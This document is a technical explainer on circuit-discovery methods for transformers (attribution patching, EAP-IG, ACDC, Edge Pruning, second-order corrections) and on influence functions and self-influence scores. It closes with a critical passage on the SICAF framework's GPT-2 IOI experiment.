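The last term, the EAP score, is the change in the sender's output multiplied by the gradient of the loss at the receiver's input. When researchers use the negative logit difference as the loss, a positive score means that corrupting the edge should hurt performance. For example, if the sender's output changes by (−2, 1) and the gradient at the receiver is (−0.5, −0.2), the score is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, a predicted fall of 0.8 in the logit difference.

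All edges into the same receiver share one gradient, which an ordinary backward pass computes. Two forward passes, one clean and one corrupted, supply the activations. EAP can therefore score every edge in GPT-2 small with three passes per pair of prompts. ACDC tests each edge at most once, and the number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes. Syed and colleagues therefore overstate the difference when they say the number of passes ACDC needs grows exponentially with the number of nodes.

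Syed and colleagues averaged the scores over many pairs of prompts and kept the *k* edges whose averages had the largest absolute values. This means that edges with a strong harmful effect, such as those from the negative name movers, can stay in the circuit. EAP had the highest AUC on two of the three tasks (IOI, Greater-Than and completing Python documentation), and ACDC with KL divergence had the highest on the third.

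This is surprising because EAP's estimates for individual edges were poor. On the documentation task, its scores explained only 27% of the variance in the true patching effects, and Syed and colleagues concluded that it overestimated the effects by a factor of about two. The worst errors they examined involved edges from the input embedding, where the metric changes nonlinearly between the clean and corrupted activations. A method can still rank edges well if it gives most of the important ones large scores, even if those scores are inaccurate. On IOI, only six edges outside the reference circuit had an absolute score above 0.25.

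Within the IOI circuit, edges from name movers and negative name movers had clearly nonzero EAP scores with opposite signs, as expected, but scores for edges from the previous token, duplicate token, induction and S-inhibition heads centred on zero. EAP may therefore be better at finding the heads that write the answer than the earlier heads that determine it.

### When the gradient is zero

If the metric is flat at the clean activation, EAP estimates that an edge has no effect, even when patching it would change the metric a lot. Suppose an edge carries a single number *z*, and the metric is min(*z*, 1), which is flat above *z* = 1. The clean value is 3 and the corrupted value is 0. Patching the edge lowers the metric from 1 to 0, but the gradient at *z* = 3 is 0, so EAP's estimate is (0 − 3) × 0 = 0. Something similar can happen in attention. When a head puts nearly all its weight on one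 position, a small change in the query hardly alters the weights, but a large change can shift them to another position.

The remedy is to measure the gradient at several points between the two values. At 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 the gradients are 1, 0 and 0. Their average is 1/3, and multiplying by −3 gives −1, the correct answer. This is a version of integrated gradients, an older technique for finding which inputs a model's prediction depends on. Hanna and colleagues combined it with EAP to make EAP-IG, which scores an edge as

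$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top\, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\!\left(s' + \tfrac{k}{m}(s - s')\right)$$

where *s* and *s′* are the token embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts. The method runs the model on *m* blends of the two prompts. At S2, for example, the input moves gradually from "Sally" to "John". Hanna and colleagues use *m* = 5, so EAP-IG costs a few times more than EAP but far less than patching every edge.

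With few steps, the average is only approximate. In the toy example, the five points in this formula are 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. Only the first is on the slope, so the estimate is −0.6, which shows that the edge matters but understates its effect by 40%.

In a real network, more steps would not remove the error entirely, because EAP-IG blends whole prompts. This changes every activation at once, whereas patching an edge changes only one. Blending the nodes' outputs instead is slower, since the computation grows with the model's depth, and Hanna and colleagues found that it performed about as well as blending prompts.

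Blended prompts also make it possible to use KL divergence as the loss, which can't work in plain EAP. Plain EAP takes its gradient from the unpatched model on the clean prompt, where the divergence from the normal output is zero. Zero is the lowest possible value, so the gradient and every edge's score are also zero. On a blended prompt, the output differs from the normal one, and the gradient is generally not zero. EAP-IG with this loss is called EAP-IG-KL. The last of its five points is the clean prompt, which contributes nothing. Zhang and colleagues used EAP, EAP-IG and EAP-IG-KL to find the circuits for their self-influence study.

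### From scores to a circuit

After the edges are ranked, a circuit must be selected from them. If we keep the *n* highest-scoring edges, some may lead nowhere or come from a head whose inputs are all corrupted. Hanna and colleagues instead used a greedy search, which builds the circuit by making the best available choice at each step, and found that it gave more faithful circuits. They then removed any node that lacked incoming or outgoing edges, and repeated this until no such nodes remained. They tried circuits of 30 to 1,000 edges, and up to 2,000 if no smaller circuit was faithful. They aimed to recover at least 85% of performance with 1–2% of the edges, or roughly 325 to 650 edges in GPT-2 small.

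Across six tasks, EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's. Circuits built from actual patching scores were sometimes better than both, so part of the remaining gap comes from approximation error. Hanna and colleagues also found that a circuit could overlap heavily with one found by hand and still be unfaithful. This weakens the earlier comparisons of ACDC and EAP, which measured only overlap.

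Even with exact patching scores, the search can omit two edges that can replace each other, because each looks unimportant while the other is intact. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) raises this objection and treats the choice of edges as a single optimisation problem. Each edge gets a mask, and gradient descent adjusts the masks to find a small set of edges that preserves the model's output when the other edges carry corrupted activations. The model's weights stay fixed.

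In each of two settings, Edge Pruning found a circuit in CodeLlama-13B that matched the model's performance with 0.04% of its edges. Of the edges in the smaller circuit, 62.7% also appeared in the larger one. However, *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) notes that the method requires extra memory and changes to the model's architecture.

### Where the errors come from

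Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, investigated why gradient estimates go wrong. They studied the version that scores whole components such as heads, not edges. Let *M* be the metric, *a* a component's activation and δ the change that patching makes to it. The error of the first-order estimate is then

$$M(a+\delta) - M(a) - \nabla_a M \cdot \delta \;=\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta \;+\; \text{remainder}$$

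*H* is the Hessian of the metric, the matrix of its second derivatives with respect to the activation. (Influence functions use a different Hessian, which contains the second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the model's parameters.) The quadratic term measures how much the metric curves in the direction of the patch.

Some earlier corrections estimated this curvature from the patched component itself, such as a neuron's activation function. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times larger than this local value and almost uncorrelated with it (r = 0.04). Most of the network's curvature arises in the later layers that the patched activation passes through. Correcting neurons' scores with local curvature gave errors above 750%, larger than the errors without correction.

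Writing out *H* for a large activation would take a lot of compute and memory, but the correction needs only the product *H*δ, called a Hessian-vector product. One backward pass gives the gradient. The dot product of the gradient and δ is a single number, and a second backward pass from that number gives *H*δ.

If the patch is large, one such correction can overshoot. Zhang and Wang therefore also split the patch into *K* equal steps and correct each one separately, so the bound on the remaining error shrinks as 1/*K*². In the toy example, the gradient and curvature are both zero at *z* = 3, so a single correction still gives 0. Five steps give −0.6, the same as the EAP-IG formula.

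They tested the corrections by comparing estimated and true patching effects for the five components with the largest true effects in each model. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Uncorrected | One correction | Five steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| GPT-2, Greater-Than | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 | 33.0 |
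| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | Too expensive |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | Too expensive |

The integrated gradients in this comparison follow a separate path for each head, unlike EAP-IG. Zhang and Wang estimate that this method would take about 25 GPU-days per task for a model the size of Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours for a single correction. The correction helps a lot on IOI in most models and very little on factual recall. Zhang and Wang write that one correction reduces error on attention heads by 72–90%, but only one of the fourteen cases in their main table shows a reduction that large.

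Zhang and Wang also use the quadratic term to flag unreliable estimates. Their reliability score is the size of this term divided by the size of the uncorrected estimate, so a score near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate. On Pythia-410M, a cutoff of 0.3 caught 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large. On GPT-2's IOI task, correcting only the components flagged at a cutoff of 0.1 gave 97% of the benefit of correcting all of them, with 28% of the computation.

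Head 4.11 was one of the heads whose estimates improved with the correction. Measured by patching, it has the seventh-largest effect on IOI, but the uncorrected estimate was 4.4 times too small and ranked it 27th. The corrected estimate ranked it 12th. Zhang and Wang call it a duplicate token head, though in Wang and colleagues' circuit it is a previous token head. It affects the answer only through several later heads, which fits Syed and colleagues' results, where the early classes of heads scored around zero.

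### What counts as a better method?

Scoring single heads accurately and finding faithful circuits are different goals. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, published in 2025, evaluates methods for locating circuits and includes measures of circuit faithfulness. Zhang and Wang report that their correction improves results on those measures. They also tested GIM, a gradient method designed for that kind of edge-level evaluation. On their own measure, GIM was significantly worse than uncorrected attribution patching in 12 of 13 cases. Its error on GPT-2's IOI task was 54.7%, three times the uncorrected figure. Zhang and Wang note that this doesn't count against GIM for its intended use.

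Relevance patching, another method from 2025, changes the rule for assigning credit to components instead of adding a correction afterwards. Zhang and Wang say it improves the faithfulness of circuits. They left it out of their comparison because it scores units of a different size, so their results don't show whether it is more accurate than the second-order correction.

### Finding heads without corrupted prompts

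All of these methods depend on the choice of corrupted prompt. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, propose spectral circuit analysis (SCA), which uses paraphrases instead. For each task, they wrote 100 examples with five paraphrases each and computed the gradient of the task's loss with respect to the model's weights. Averaging the gradients over paraphrases should cancel the effects of wording and leave what the task requires.

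They then group the averaged gradients by layer, keeping attention and MLPs separate. Within each group, a singular value decomposition finds the few directions that account for 95% of the variation across examples. A head scores highly if the gradients in its group point in consistent directions and the head has a large share of the main directions.

On IOI, SCA's ten highest-ranked heads were all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues identified. Ten heads picked at random would include about two of the 26. EAP-IG's top ten were also all among them. On the six tasks in the main comparison, SCA's rankings were about as good as those of the EAP methods or better. SCA produced its rankings without corrupted prompts, though evaluating them still required such prompts.

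SCA ranks heads and MLP matrices but not the edges between them, so it can't show how information travels. Like EAP, it may also miss components that matter but have zero gradient. In the toy example, the weights that produce *z* have zero gradient at *z* = 3, so SCA would miss them unless other examples fell on the slope. The evaluation is also hard to interpret, because the paper describes it in one place as restoring clean activations in a corrupted run and in another as the reverse.

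### Learning to prune

ACDC and EAP-IG start from scratch for every task. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) trained a single neural network, called a policy, to prune GPT-2 small for many tasks. EAP-IG first narrows the graph to 3,000 candidate edges. At each step the policy can remove 1, 3, 10 or 30 edges, cut every remaining edge out of one component, or stop. One run of the model then measures how faithful the remaining circuit is. The reward rises as the circuit shrinks but drops sharply if faithfulness falls below a target.

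Khadka trained the policy on twelve tasks, four variants each of IOI, Greater-Than and the Python documentation task, and tested it on seven others. The table shows some of the comparisons with ACDC and greedy EAP-IG. The goal was a faithfulness of 0.9, meaning here that the KL divergence is at most a tenth of its value with every edge cut. This measure differs from the one based on logit difference, so the circuit sizes are not directly comparable with those for Hanna and colleagues' target.

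| Task | ACDC: edges (model runs) | EAP-IG with task metric: edges | Learned policy: edges (model runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 211 (11,918) | 1,000 | 1,123 (2,528) |
| Greater-Than | 84 (4,383) | 100 | 464 (2,529) |
| Gendered pronoun | 67 (4,155) | 100 | 390 (2,422) |
| Simple syllogism | 108 (7,682) | Target not reached with 3,000 | 290 (2,446) |
| Country and capital | Target not reached; best 0.72 | Target not reached with 3,000 | 650 (2,364), faithfulness 0.89 |

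ACDC found the smallest circuit on nine of the ten tasks, while EAP-IG used by far the least computation. EAP-IG did well on tasks such as Greater-Than, where a few edges account for most of the model's behavior, but needed many more edges for IOI. The policy's figures leave out most of the computation it required. Training took about 600,000 runs of the model, and the results for new tasks include further training of about 40,000 runs each, more than ACDC needed for any task. Khadka therefore claims only that a network can learn a pruning procedure that carries over to new tasks, not that it saves computation.

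Between 30% and 50% of the edges the policy kept had EAP-IG scores too low to be included in a circuit of the same size chosen by score alone. Deleting those edges reduced faithfulness on nine of the ten tasks, so most of these circuits depended on edges that EAP-IG had ranked too low.

The gap between ACDC and EAP-IG may be wider in larger models. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), EAP-IG's circuits recovered 2–15% of the original accuracy in models with more than 160 million parameters, compared with 79–99% for ACDC's. The comparison used the circuit sizes that ACDC had selected, which favours ACDC. EAP-IG might have done much better with more edges.

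As a compromise between the two approaches, Syed and colleagues recommended running EAP first and then ACDC on the remaining edges. In their test on the Python documentation task, this matched the handmade circuit better than EAP alone. However, the first stage has to keep enough of the graph, because the second can't recover an edge that the first removed. Khadka had to exclude induction, the continuation of repeated text, for this reason. Finding a faithful circuit for it required about 16,000 candidate edges, half of all the edges in GPT-2 small.

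## What does a self-influence score measure?

Circuit methods change a model's activations but not its weights. Influence functions estimate how the trained weights, and with them the model's predictions, would change if the training data were slightly different. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to a 1974 paper by Hampel in robust statistics, the study of how far a few odd observations can distort an estimate. Statisticians first used these tools on very small problems, such as one from 1980 with 24 observations and 10 parameters. Koh and Liang adapted them to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017).

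### Giving one example more weight

Training looks for the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimise the average loss over *n* examples:

$$R(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(z_i, \theta)$$

We could measure how much one training example *z* matters by deleting it, training again and comparing the two models, but doing this for every example would take far too much computation. Koh and Liang instead consider what happens when *z* gets a small extra weight ε, so that training minimises *R*(θ) + ε*L*(*z*, θ). Working out the effect of this extra weight takes four steps.

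1. At the new minimum $\hat\theta_\varepsilon$ the gradient is zero, so $\nabla R(\hat\theta_\varepsilon) + \varepsilon \nabla L(z, \hat\theta_\varepsilon) = 0$.
2. For a small ε the parameters move only a little, by Δ. To first order, $\nabla R(\hat\theta + \Delta) \approx \nabla R(\hat\theta) + H\Delta$, where *H* is the Hessian of the training loss. The term $\nabla R(\hat\theta)$ is zero, because the old parameters were at a minimum too.
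3. This leaves $H\Delta + \varepsilon \nabla L(z, \hat\theta) \approx 0$, ignoring terms that multiply ε by Δ.
4. Solving for Δ and dividing by ε gives the influence of *z* on the parameters:

$$\frac{d\hat\theta_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon}\bigg|_{\varepsilon=0} = -H^{-1}\nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$$

The gradient is the direction in which *z* alone would push the parameters. The inverse Hessian adjusts that push for what Koh and Liang call the "resistance" of the other examples. The parameters barely move in directions where the training loss curves steeply, because even a small move would hurt the fit to the rest of the data, but one example can move them a long way where the loss is nearly flat.

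The chain rule then gives the effect on the loss for any other example *z′*:

$$\frac{dL(z', \hat\theta_\varepsilon)}{d\varepsilon}\bigg|_{\varepsilon=0} = -\nabla L(z', \hat\theta)^\top H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$$

Deleting *z* is the same as setting ε to −1/*n*, so multiplying this expression by −1/*n* predicts the effect of retraining without *z*, with no need to retrain. Koh and Liang found that such predictions closely matched the actual changes after retraining for a simple classifier of handwritten digits. The match is much less reliable in deep networks.

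### Scoring an example against itself

Self-influence is the case where *z′* and *z* are the same example. Writing *g* for the gradient of its loss, the score is

$$\text{self-influence}(z) = g^\top H^{-1} g$$

The self-influence score divided by *n* estimates how much worse the model would fit *z* if it had not trained on *z*. For a sentence outside the training data, it estimates how much better the model would fit the sentence after also training on it.

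Papers differ in whether they put a minus sign in front of the score. Koh and Liang include it because they measure how fast the loss rises as *z* gains weight. If the Hessian is positive definite, meaning the training loss curves upwards in every direction, then $g^\top H^{-1} g$ is positive for any nonzero gradient. The version with the minus sign is then negative, as expected, because giving an example more weight lowers the loss on it.

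*Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) reverses the sign, so a positive score means that removing the example would make the model less confident in a prediction. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, also drop the minus sign because they estimate the effect of removal. Grosse and colleagues keep it, but they track the log probability of a text instead of its loss, which flips the sign again. Zhang and colleagues include the minus sign in their definition of self-influence. If their Hessian is positive definite, any positive scores must come from the formula without the minus sign.

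### Four points and a line

The score is easy to compute by hand for a regression with a single parameter. The model predicts *y* as θ*x*, and the loss is half the squared error. The four training examples (*x*, *y*) are (1, 1), (1, 1), (1, 2) and (3, 3).

The best slope is the sum of *xy* divided by the sum of *x*², which is 13/12, or about 1.083. The gradient of each example's loss is its residual (the observed *y* minus the prediction) times −*x*. The Hessian is the mean of *x*², which is 12/4 = 3. An example's self-influence is therefore its squared residual times its squared *x*, divided by 3.

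| Example | Residual | Self-influence | Predicted rise in its loss if removed | Actual rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x* = 1, *y* = 1 (twice) | −0.083 | 0.002 | 0.0006 | 0.0007 |
| *x* = 1, *y* = 2 | 0.917 | 0.280 | 0.070 | 0.080 |
| *x* = 3, *y* = 3 | −0.250 | 0.188 | 0.047 | 0.469 |

The third example has the highest score because it is far from the line. The fourth is much closer, but it scores two-thirds as high because its *x* is unusual. Koh and Liang describe the same two factors in a classifier, where an example's influence grows with its training loss and with how much its gradient points in a direction that the other examples barely constrain.

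For the fourth example, the prediction is wrong by a factor of ten. This example supplies 9 of the 12 units in the sum of *x*², so removing it leaves the slope much less constrained. The formula still uses the curvature measured with the example included, so it predicts that the slope will rise by 0.06, but the slope rises by 0.25. Ranked by the true effect of removal, the fourth example would come first, well ahead of the third. Self-influence can therefore rank examples in the wrong order even in a model that meets every assumption of the derivation.

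The first and third examples have the same input, so the model multiplies 1 by 13/12 in both cases and gives the same output. Yet the third example's score is 121 times higher, only because its *y* is different, and the model never receives *y* as an input. A high score therefore can't mean that the model relied more heavily on an input when it computed a prediction. An example that the model fits perfectly scores zero, no matter how much the prediction depends on the input.

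In a language model, the next word of the text takes the place of *y*. Suppose GPT-2 is given the IOI sentence up to "gave a drink to" and assigns 49% to "Mary" and 1.4% to "John". The loss on the next word is 0.71 if the text continues with "Mary" and 4.27 if it continues with "John", and the gradient will usually be larger for "John" too. All the activations that led to the prediction are the same in both cases.

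Some recent work on influence between different sentences treats self-influence as a nuisance and divides it out. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, looked for the training sentences that teach a model grammar. They divided each sentence's influence by the square root of its self-influence so that sentences with large gradients would not dominate every ranking. Sindlinger and colleagues go further and scale both gradients to length one. This gives every example a self-influence of exactly 1, so self-influence no longer distinguishes between examples.

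### Mislabelled and memorised examples

Researchers have mostly used self-influence to check training data. A mislabelled example is an outlier, and the model can learn its wrong label only from that example, so its score tends to be high. Koh and Liang flipped the labels of a tenth of 4,147 emails and trained a simple spam filter on them. Checking the emails in order of self-influence found the flipped labels faster than checking them in order of training loss or at random. The improvement over training loss suggests that the inverse Hessian adds useful information beyond how badly the model fits each email.

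Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, replaced the Hessian with the history of training. Their method, TracIn, adds up how much the loss on *z′* falls each time the training process uses *z*. As *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey, points out, other methods ask how a different training set would change the model, while TracIn takes the training set as given and follows the parameters over time. The practical version uses checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved during training. With step size η and parameters *w* at each of *k* checkpoints, self-influence becomes

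$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i \,\lVert \nabla L(w_i, z) \rVert^2$$

This score is never negative, and it doesn't assume that training reached a minimum. Pruthi and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, after changing a tenth of the training labels to the incorrect label that a model scored highest. The 20% of images with the highest self-influence scores included more than 80% of the mislabeled images, while the top 20% ranked by influence functions or by a third method included less than 50%.

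The checkpoints probably explain part of that gap. A tenth of the training labels were wrong, and by the end of training the network matched 99.6% of all labels, so it must have learned at least 96% of the wrong ones. Those probably no longer produced much loss. An example that was hard to learn can have a tiny gradient once the model has learned it. In a separate test on handwritten digits, Pruthi and colleagues found that a single checkpoint from the middle of training matched the full TracIn scores better than the last checkpoint.

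*What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) used self-influence to define memorisation. Its score is the probability that a model labels an example correctly when the example is in its training data, minus the probability when it is not. Feldman and Zhang estimated this by training many networks instead of using the gradient approximation. For CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 categories, they trained 4,000 networks, each on a random 70% of the images. For each image, they compared the networks trained on it with the rest.

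Images with scores near 0 looked typical of their category. Those near 1 were a mixture of unusual, ambiguous and mislabelled images, so a high score alone doesn't show that a label is wrong. Many high-scoring images were useful for training. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, about 32% of the training images scored at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number at random. Feldman and Zhang argue that networks memorise rare examples because this helps them with similar rare cases later.

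### One layer at a time

A score for a single layer uses only the gradient and curvature of that layer's parameters. It estimates how much the example's loss would fall if training could adjust only that layer. The scores for separate layers need not add up to the full score.

Take a model with two layers of one parameter each, where both gradients are 1. Let the Hessian have 2 on its diagonal and 1 elsewhere. The full score is 2/3, but each layer on its own scores 1/2, for a total of 1. The layer scores ignore the interaction between the parameters, which makes moving both at once costlier than making the two moves separately. Grosse and colleagues use an approximation that sets all such interactions between layers to zero. The influence then splits exactly into one term per layer:

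$$g^\top H^{-1} g \;\approx\; \sum_{\ell} g_\ell^\top H_\ell^{-1} g_\ell$$

The split is tidy because of the approximation, and the true Hessian may not allow it.

The score for layer 5 depends partly on later layers, so it doesn't measure only what the model has worked out by layer 5. The gradient for a layer's weights combines the activations that enter the layer with an error signal that travels back from the final loss. Changing layer 9 can therefore change the score for layer 5, even though layer 5 runs first and its activations stay the same. Zhang and colleagues compute their scores layer by layer within a circuit, so this applies to their scores too.

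Restricting the calculation can also change the result greatly. Feldman and Zhang tried a faster version of their method, in which they trained one network on all the images, froze everything below the last layer, and retrained only that layer on the random subsets. This was 720 times faster, but it found only 38 memorised images, compared with 18,099 for the full method. The frozen layers had already learned from every image, including those left out when the last layer was retrained. They gave the memorised images representations close to those of other images in the same category, so the last layer had little left to memorise.

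The result can be reconciled with the success of TracIn, which also used only the last layer on CIFAR-10. TracIn used gradients from earlier in training, when the network had not yet fitted many of the wrong labels. A last-layer gradient can show that an example is hard to fit without showing which layers end up storing it.

### One token at a time

The loss on a sentence is the sum of the losses on its tokens, so its gradient is the sum of their gradients. One way to score a token is to put only that token's loss into the formula. The result measures how much training on this one prediction would improve it. These scores don't add up to the score for the sentence. If the model had one parameter and a Hessian of 1, two tokens with gradients of 1 and −1 would each score 1, but a sentence made up of them would score 0 because the gradients cancel.

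Grosse and colleagues instead split the gradient by the token position at which the model applies its weights. They warn that a position's share reflects the whole sequence, because the activations there carry information from earlier tokens and the error signal includes the losses on later ones. For example, if attention heads collect information at a comma, the comma may receive a large share even though deleting it would change little.

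Labels can also mislead here, because a model predicts each token from the position before it. When Grosse and colleagues coloured the phrase "President George Washington" by influence, "President" was often highlighted because the model predicts "George" at that position. They also found the signs of individual tokens' influence hard to interpret and learned little from them.

In the IOI sentence, these choices change what the score measures at the second "John" (S2). A score based on that token's own loss concerns how well the model predicted "John" after "the store,". The circuit instead uses the token to predict "Mary" several words later. If we take only the loss on "Mary" and split its gradient by token position, the share at S2 measures how much changing the weights there could improve the final answer. This is closer to the circuit's task, but it still concerns what the model could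 learn from the sentence rather than how it arrived at its answer.

Grosse and colleagues also tried to directly measure the effect of erasing one token from a training sequence. They removed the token's term from the loss to erase it as a target, and set its embedding to zero to erase it as an input. They did not consider zeroing the embedding a satisfying solution.

### Approximating the inverse Hessian

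GPT-2 small has about 124 million parameters, so its Hessian has roughly 15 quadrillion entries, which makes it too large to store or invert. The usual workaround starts with Hessian-vector products, which the correction to attribution patching also uses. These products give $Hv$, but self-influence requires $H^{-1}v$, where $v$ is the example's gradient.

The vector $H^{-1}v$ is the *t* that minimises $\tfrac{1}{2}t^\top H t - v^\top t$, so one option is to search for it with the conjugate gradient algorithm, which uses only Hessian-vector products. Each step has to go through all the training data, which is slow for a large dataset.

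Koh and Liang found it faster to use a series:

$$H^{-1} = I + (I - H) + (I - H)^2 + (I - H)^3 + \dots$$

For a single number *h*, this is the expansion of 1/*h* in powers of 1 − *h*, which converges only if *h* is between 0 and 2. For a matrix, every eigenvalue (the curvature along one of the matrix's natural directions) must lie in that range. Koh and Liang use the stricter condition that no eigenvalue exceeds 1.

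The regression example breaks the condition. Its Hessian is 3, so the series runs 1 − 2 + 4 − 8 and never settles. The remedy is to multiply the Hessian by a small constant *c*, invert the result, and multiply by *c* again. With *c* = 1/4 the scaled Hessian is 0.75. The partial sums, multiplied by *c*, are 0.25, 0.3125 and 0.328, and they approach the correct value of 1/3. In practice, a program adds one term at a time by repeating

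$$r_j = v + (I - cH)\,r_{j-1}, \qquad r_0 = v$$

and takes *c* times the final *r* as its estimate. Each step can use a random batch of training examples in place of the full dataset. This algorithm is known as LiSSA. Zhang and colleagues also use the series with a scaling constant.

Small eigenvalues make the series converge slowly. If a scaled eigenvalue is 0.01, the sum needs about 460 terms to come within 1% of the right answer. Grosse and colleagues note that LiSSA often takes thousands of steps, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient.

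Negative eigenvalues are a worse problem, and scaling can't fix them. An eigenvalue of −0.1 produces powers of 1.1, which grow without limit. Such eigenvalues are common in neural networks because training usually stops before reaching a minimum. Damping adds a constant λ to every eigenvalue, which makes them all positive if λ is large enough. Koh and Liang used λ = 0.01 for a small image network that had not finished training.

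Damping also changes what the score means, because it penalises any movement away from the current parameters. This can alter comparisons between layers. Suppose one layer has gradient 1 and curvature 1, and another has gradient 0.1 and curvature 0.01. Without damping, both score 1. With a damping term of λ = 0.01, the first scores 0.99 and the second 0.5, even though the model and the example are the same.

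Grosse and colleagues use damping and replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix, which has no negative eigenvalues. This matrix approximates the Hessian by treating the network's outputs as a linear function of its parameters. To invert the Gauss-Newton matrix, they use eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (EK-FAC).

1. Treat the layers as independent, so that each has its own, smaller matrix.
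2. Within a layer, the gradient of the weights is a product of the layer's input and the error signal at its output. Assume that these two are statistically independent. The layer's matrix then follows from two much smaller ones, which record how the inputs vary and how the error signals vary.
3. Find the eigenvectors of the two small matrices. Together they supply a set of directions for the whole layer.
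4. Measure how much the gradients actually vary along each direction, which corrects some of the error from the independence assumption.
5. Add λ to each of these values and divide by them. This takes the place of inverting the matrix.

The first weight matrix of an MLP in GPT-2 small has 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, so the full curvature matrix for that layer would have over 5 trillion entries, while the two small matrices have about 10 million between them. In tests by Grosse and colleagues, EK-FAC was about as accurate as LiSSA and orders of magnitude faster, and they applied it to models with up to 52 billion parameters. The correction in step 4 may not matter much, since scores with and without it had rank correlations of at least 0.97 in a small comparison by Sindlinger and colleagues.

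Grosse and colleagues included only the MLP weights and treated attention as fixed. Scores computed this way for IOI would leave out the weights of all 26 heads in the circuit. Sindlinger and colleagues' version covers every linear layer except the embedding and the output layer, so it includes the attention heads.

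## How were the two methods combined, and what was reported for GPT-2?

Zhang and colleagues published the Self-Influence Circuit Analysis Framework (SICAF) in April 2025 in the Findings of NAACL, a computational linguistics conference. They start from earlier evidence that language models solve problems through implicit "reasoning trees", in which intermediate results combine into an answer. People can solve the same problem in several ways, so Zhang and colleagues wanted to know which way a model uses. They say they are the first to apply influence functions to this question.

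### Three stages

1. Find a circuit for the task with an existing automatic method. Zhang and colleagues tried EAP, EAP-IG and EAP-IG-KL.
2. Compute a self-influence score for every token of a sentence in every layer of the circuit.
3. Compare the tokens' scores from layer to layer and infer the model's thought process from the changes.

The score for a token *x* in layer ℓ is

$$I_\ell(x,x) = -\,\nabla_{\theta_\ell} L(x)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_{\theta_\ell} L(x)$$

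where θ<sub>ℓ</sub> stands for the weights of the heads and MLP that the circuit contains in that layer. For example, one of their EAP-IG-KL circuits has three heads and no MLP in layer 9. A token's score there estimates how much its loss could fall if training could change only those three heads.

Zhang and colleagues do not say whether a token's loss in this calculation is the loss on predicting that token or the loss on the final answer, which measure different things. They also do not say whether the rest of the model runs normally while they compute the gradients. They describe the Hessian-vector product using derivatives with respect to the input tokens instead of the weights. This is probably a mistake, because the result would not fit the formula above.

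It is also unclear which Hessian they used. An influence function needs the curvature of the loss over the whole training set, but their printed algorithm takes only a model, one sample, the choice of circuit method and a scaling constant. If the Hessian comes from that sample alone, the score leaves out the curvature from the other examples. In the four-point regression from the previous section, the score would reduce to the squared residual. The point far from the line would score 0.84 and the point with the unusual *x* would score 0.06, compared with 0.28 and 0.19 when the Hessian covers all four points.

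Zhang and colleagues apply the inverse Hessian using the series expansion with a scaling constant *c*. In the main text they multiply the result by *c* again at the end, as the method requires, but the algorithm omits this step. Because the algorithm scales the Hessian only in layers where it is too large, following it literally would inflate the scores in only those layers. They do not give the value of *c* or the number of terms, and they do not mention damping.

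The third stage has no formula. The user examines how the scores vary across tokens in each layer to "identify significant contributions", but the algorithm sets no threshold for significance. Its output is token scores for each layer, which do not show which earlier results feed into which later ones. To build a tree, the user has to supply those links by interpretation.

### Why restrict the calculation to a circuit?

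Zhang and colleagues consider self-influence infeasible to compute for all the parameters of a large model. A circuit contains fewer parameters, so the gradients have fewer entries and the Hessian is smaller.

The saving in parameters is smaller than you would expect from the number of edges, because a single edge into an MLP brings all of that MLP's weights into the calculation. An MLP in GPT-2 small has about 4.7 million weights, as many as 24 attention heads. Zhang and colleagues report that their better circuits level off at around 35% of the model's parameters. A simple count of weights gives 44% for one of their smallest listed circuits, which has 100 edges but includes eleven of the twelve MLPs. This is above the level they report, so they may be counting differently. Another 100-edge circuit, with only four MLPs, has about 18%.

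Working on one layer at a time saves much more. The Hessian shrinks from roughly 15 quadrillion entries for the full model to about 50 trillion for one complete layer, and to about 350 billion for the three heads in the layer 9 example. Zhang and colleagues use Hessian-vector products, so they never write out these matrices, but the vectors they store shrink too. The saving in time is probably smaller, because computing the gradient for a head in layer 9 still requires backpropagating through every layer above it. They report no running times, and they still list the computation self-influence requires among their limitations.

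### The GPT-2 experiment

Zhang and colleagues used 1,000 IOI sentences made with Wang and colleagues' generator. In one, Danielle and Andrew have fun at the office, and the prompt ends with "Andrew gave a computer to". Each sentence has two corrupted versions. One replaces the second "Andrew" with an unrelated name such as "Jeremy", so no name repeats. The other, which they call "corrupted hard", replaces it with "Danielle", which makes "Andrew" the right answer. They describe both versions as making the prediction harder, but don't say which one they used to find the circuits.

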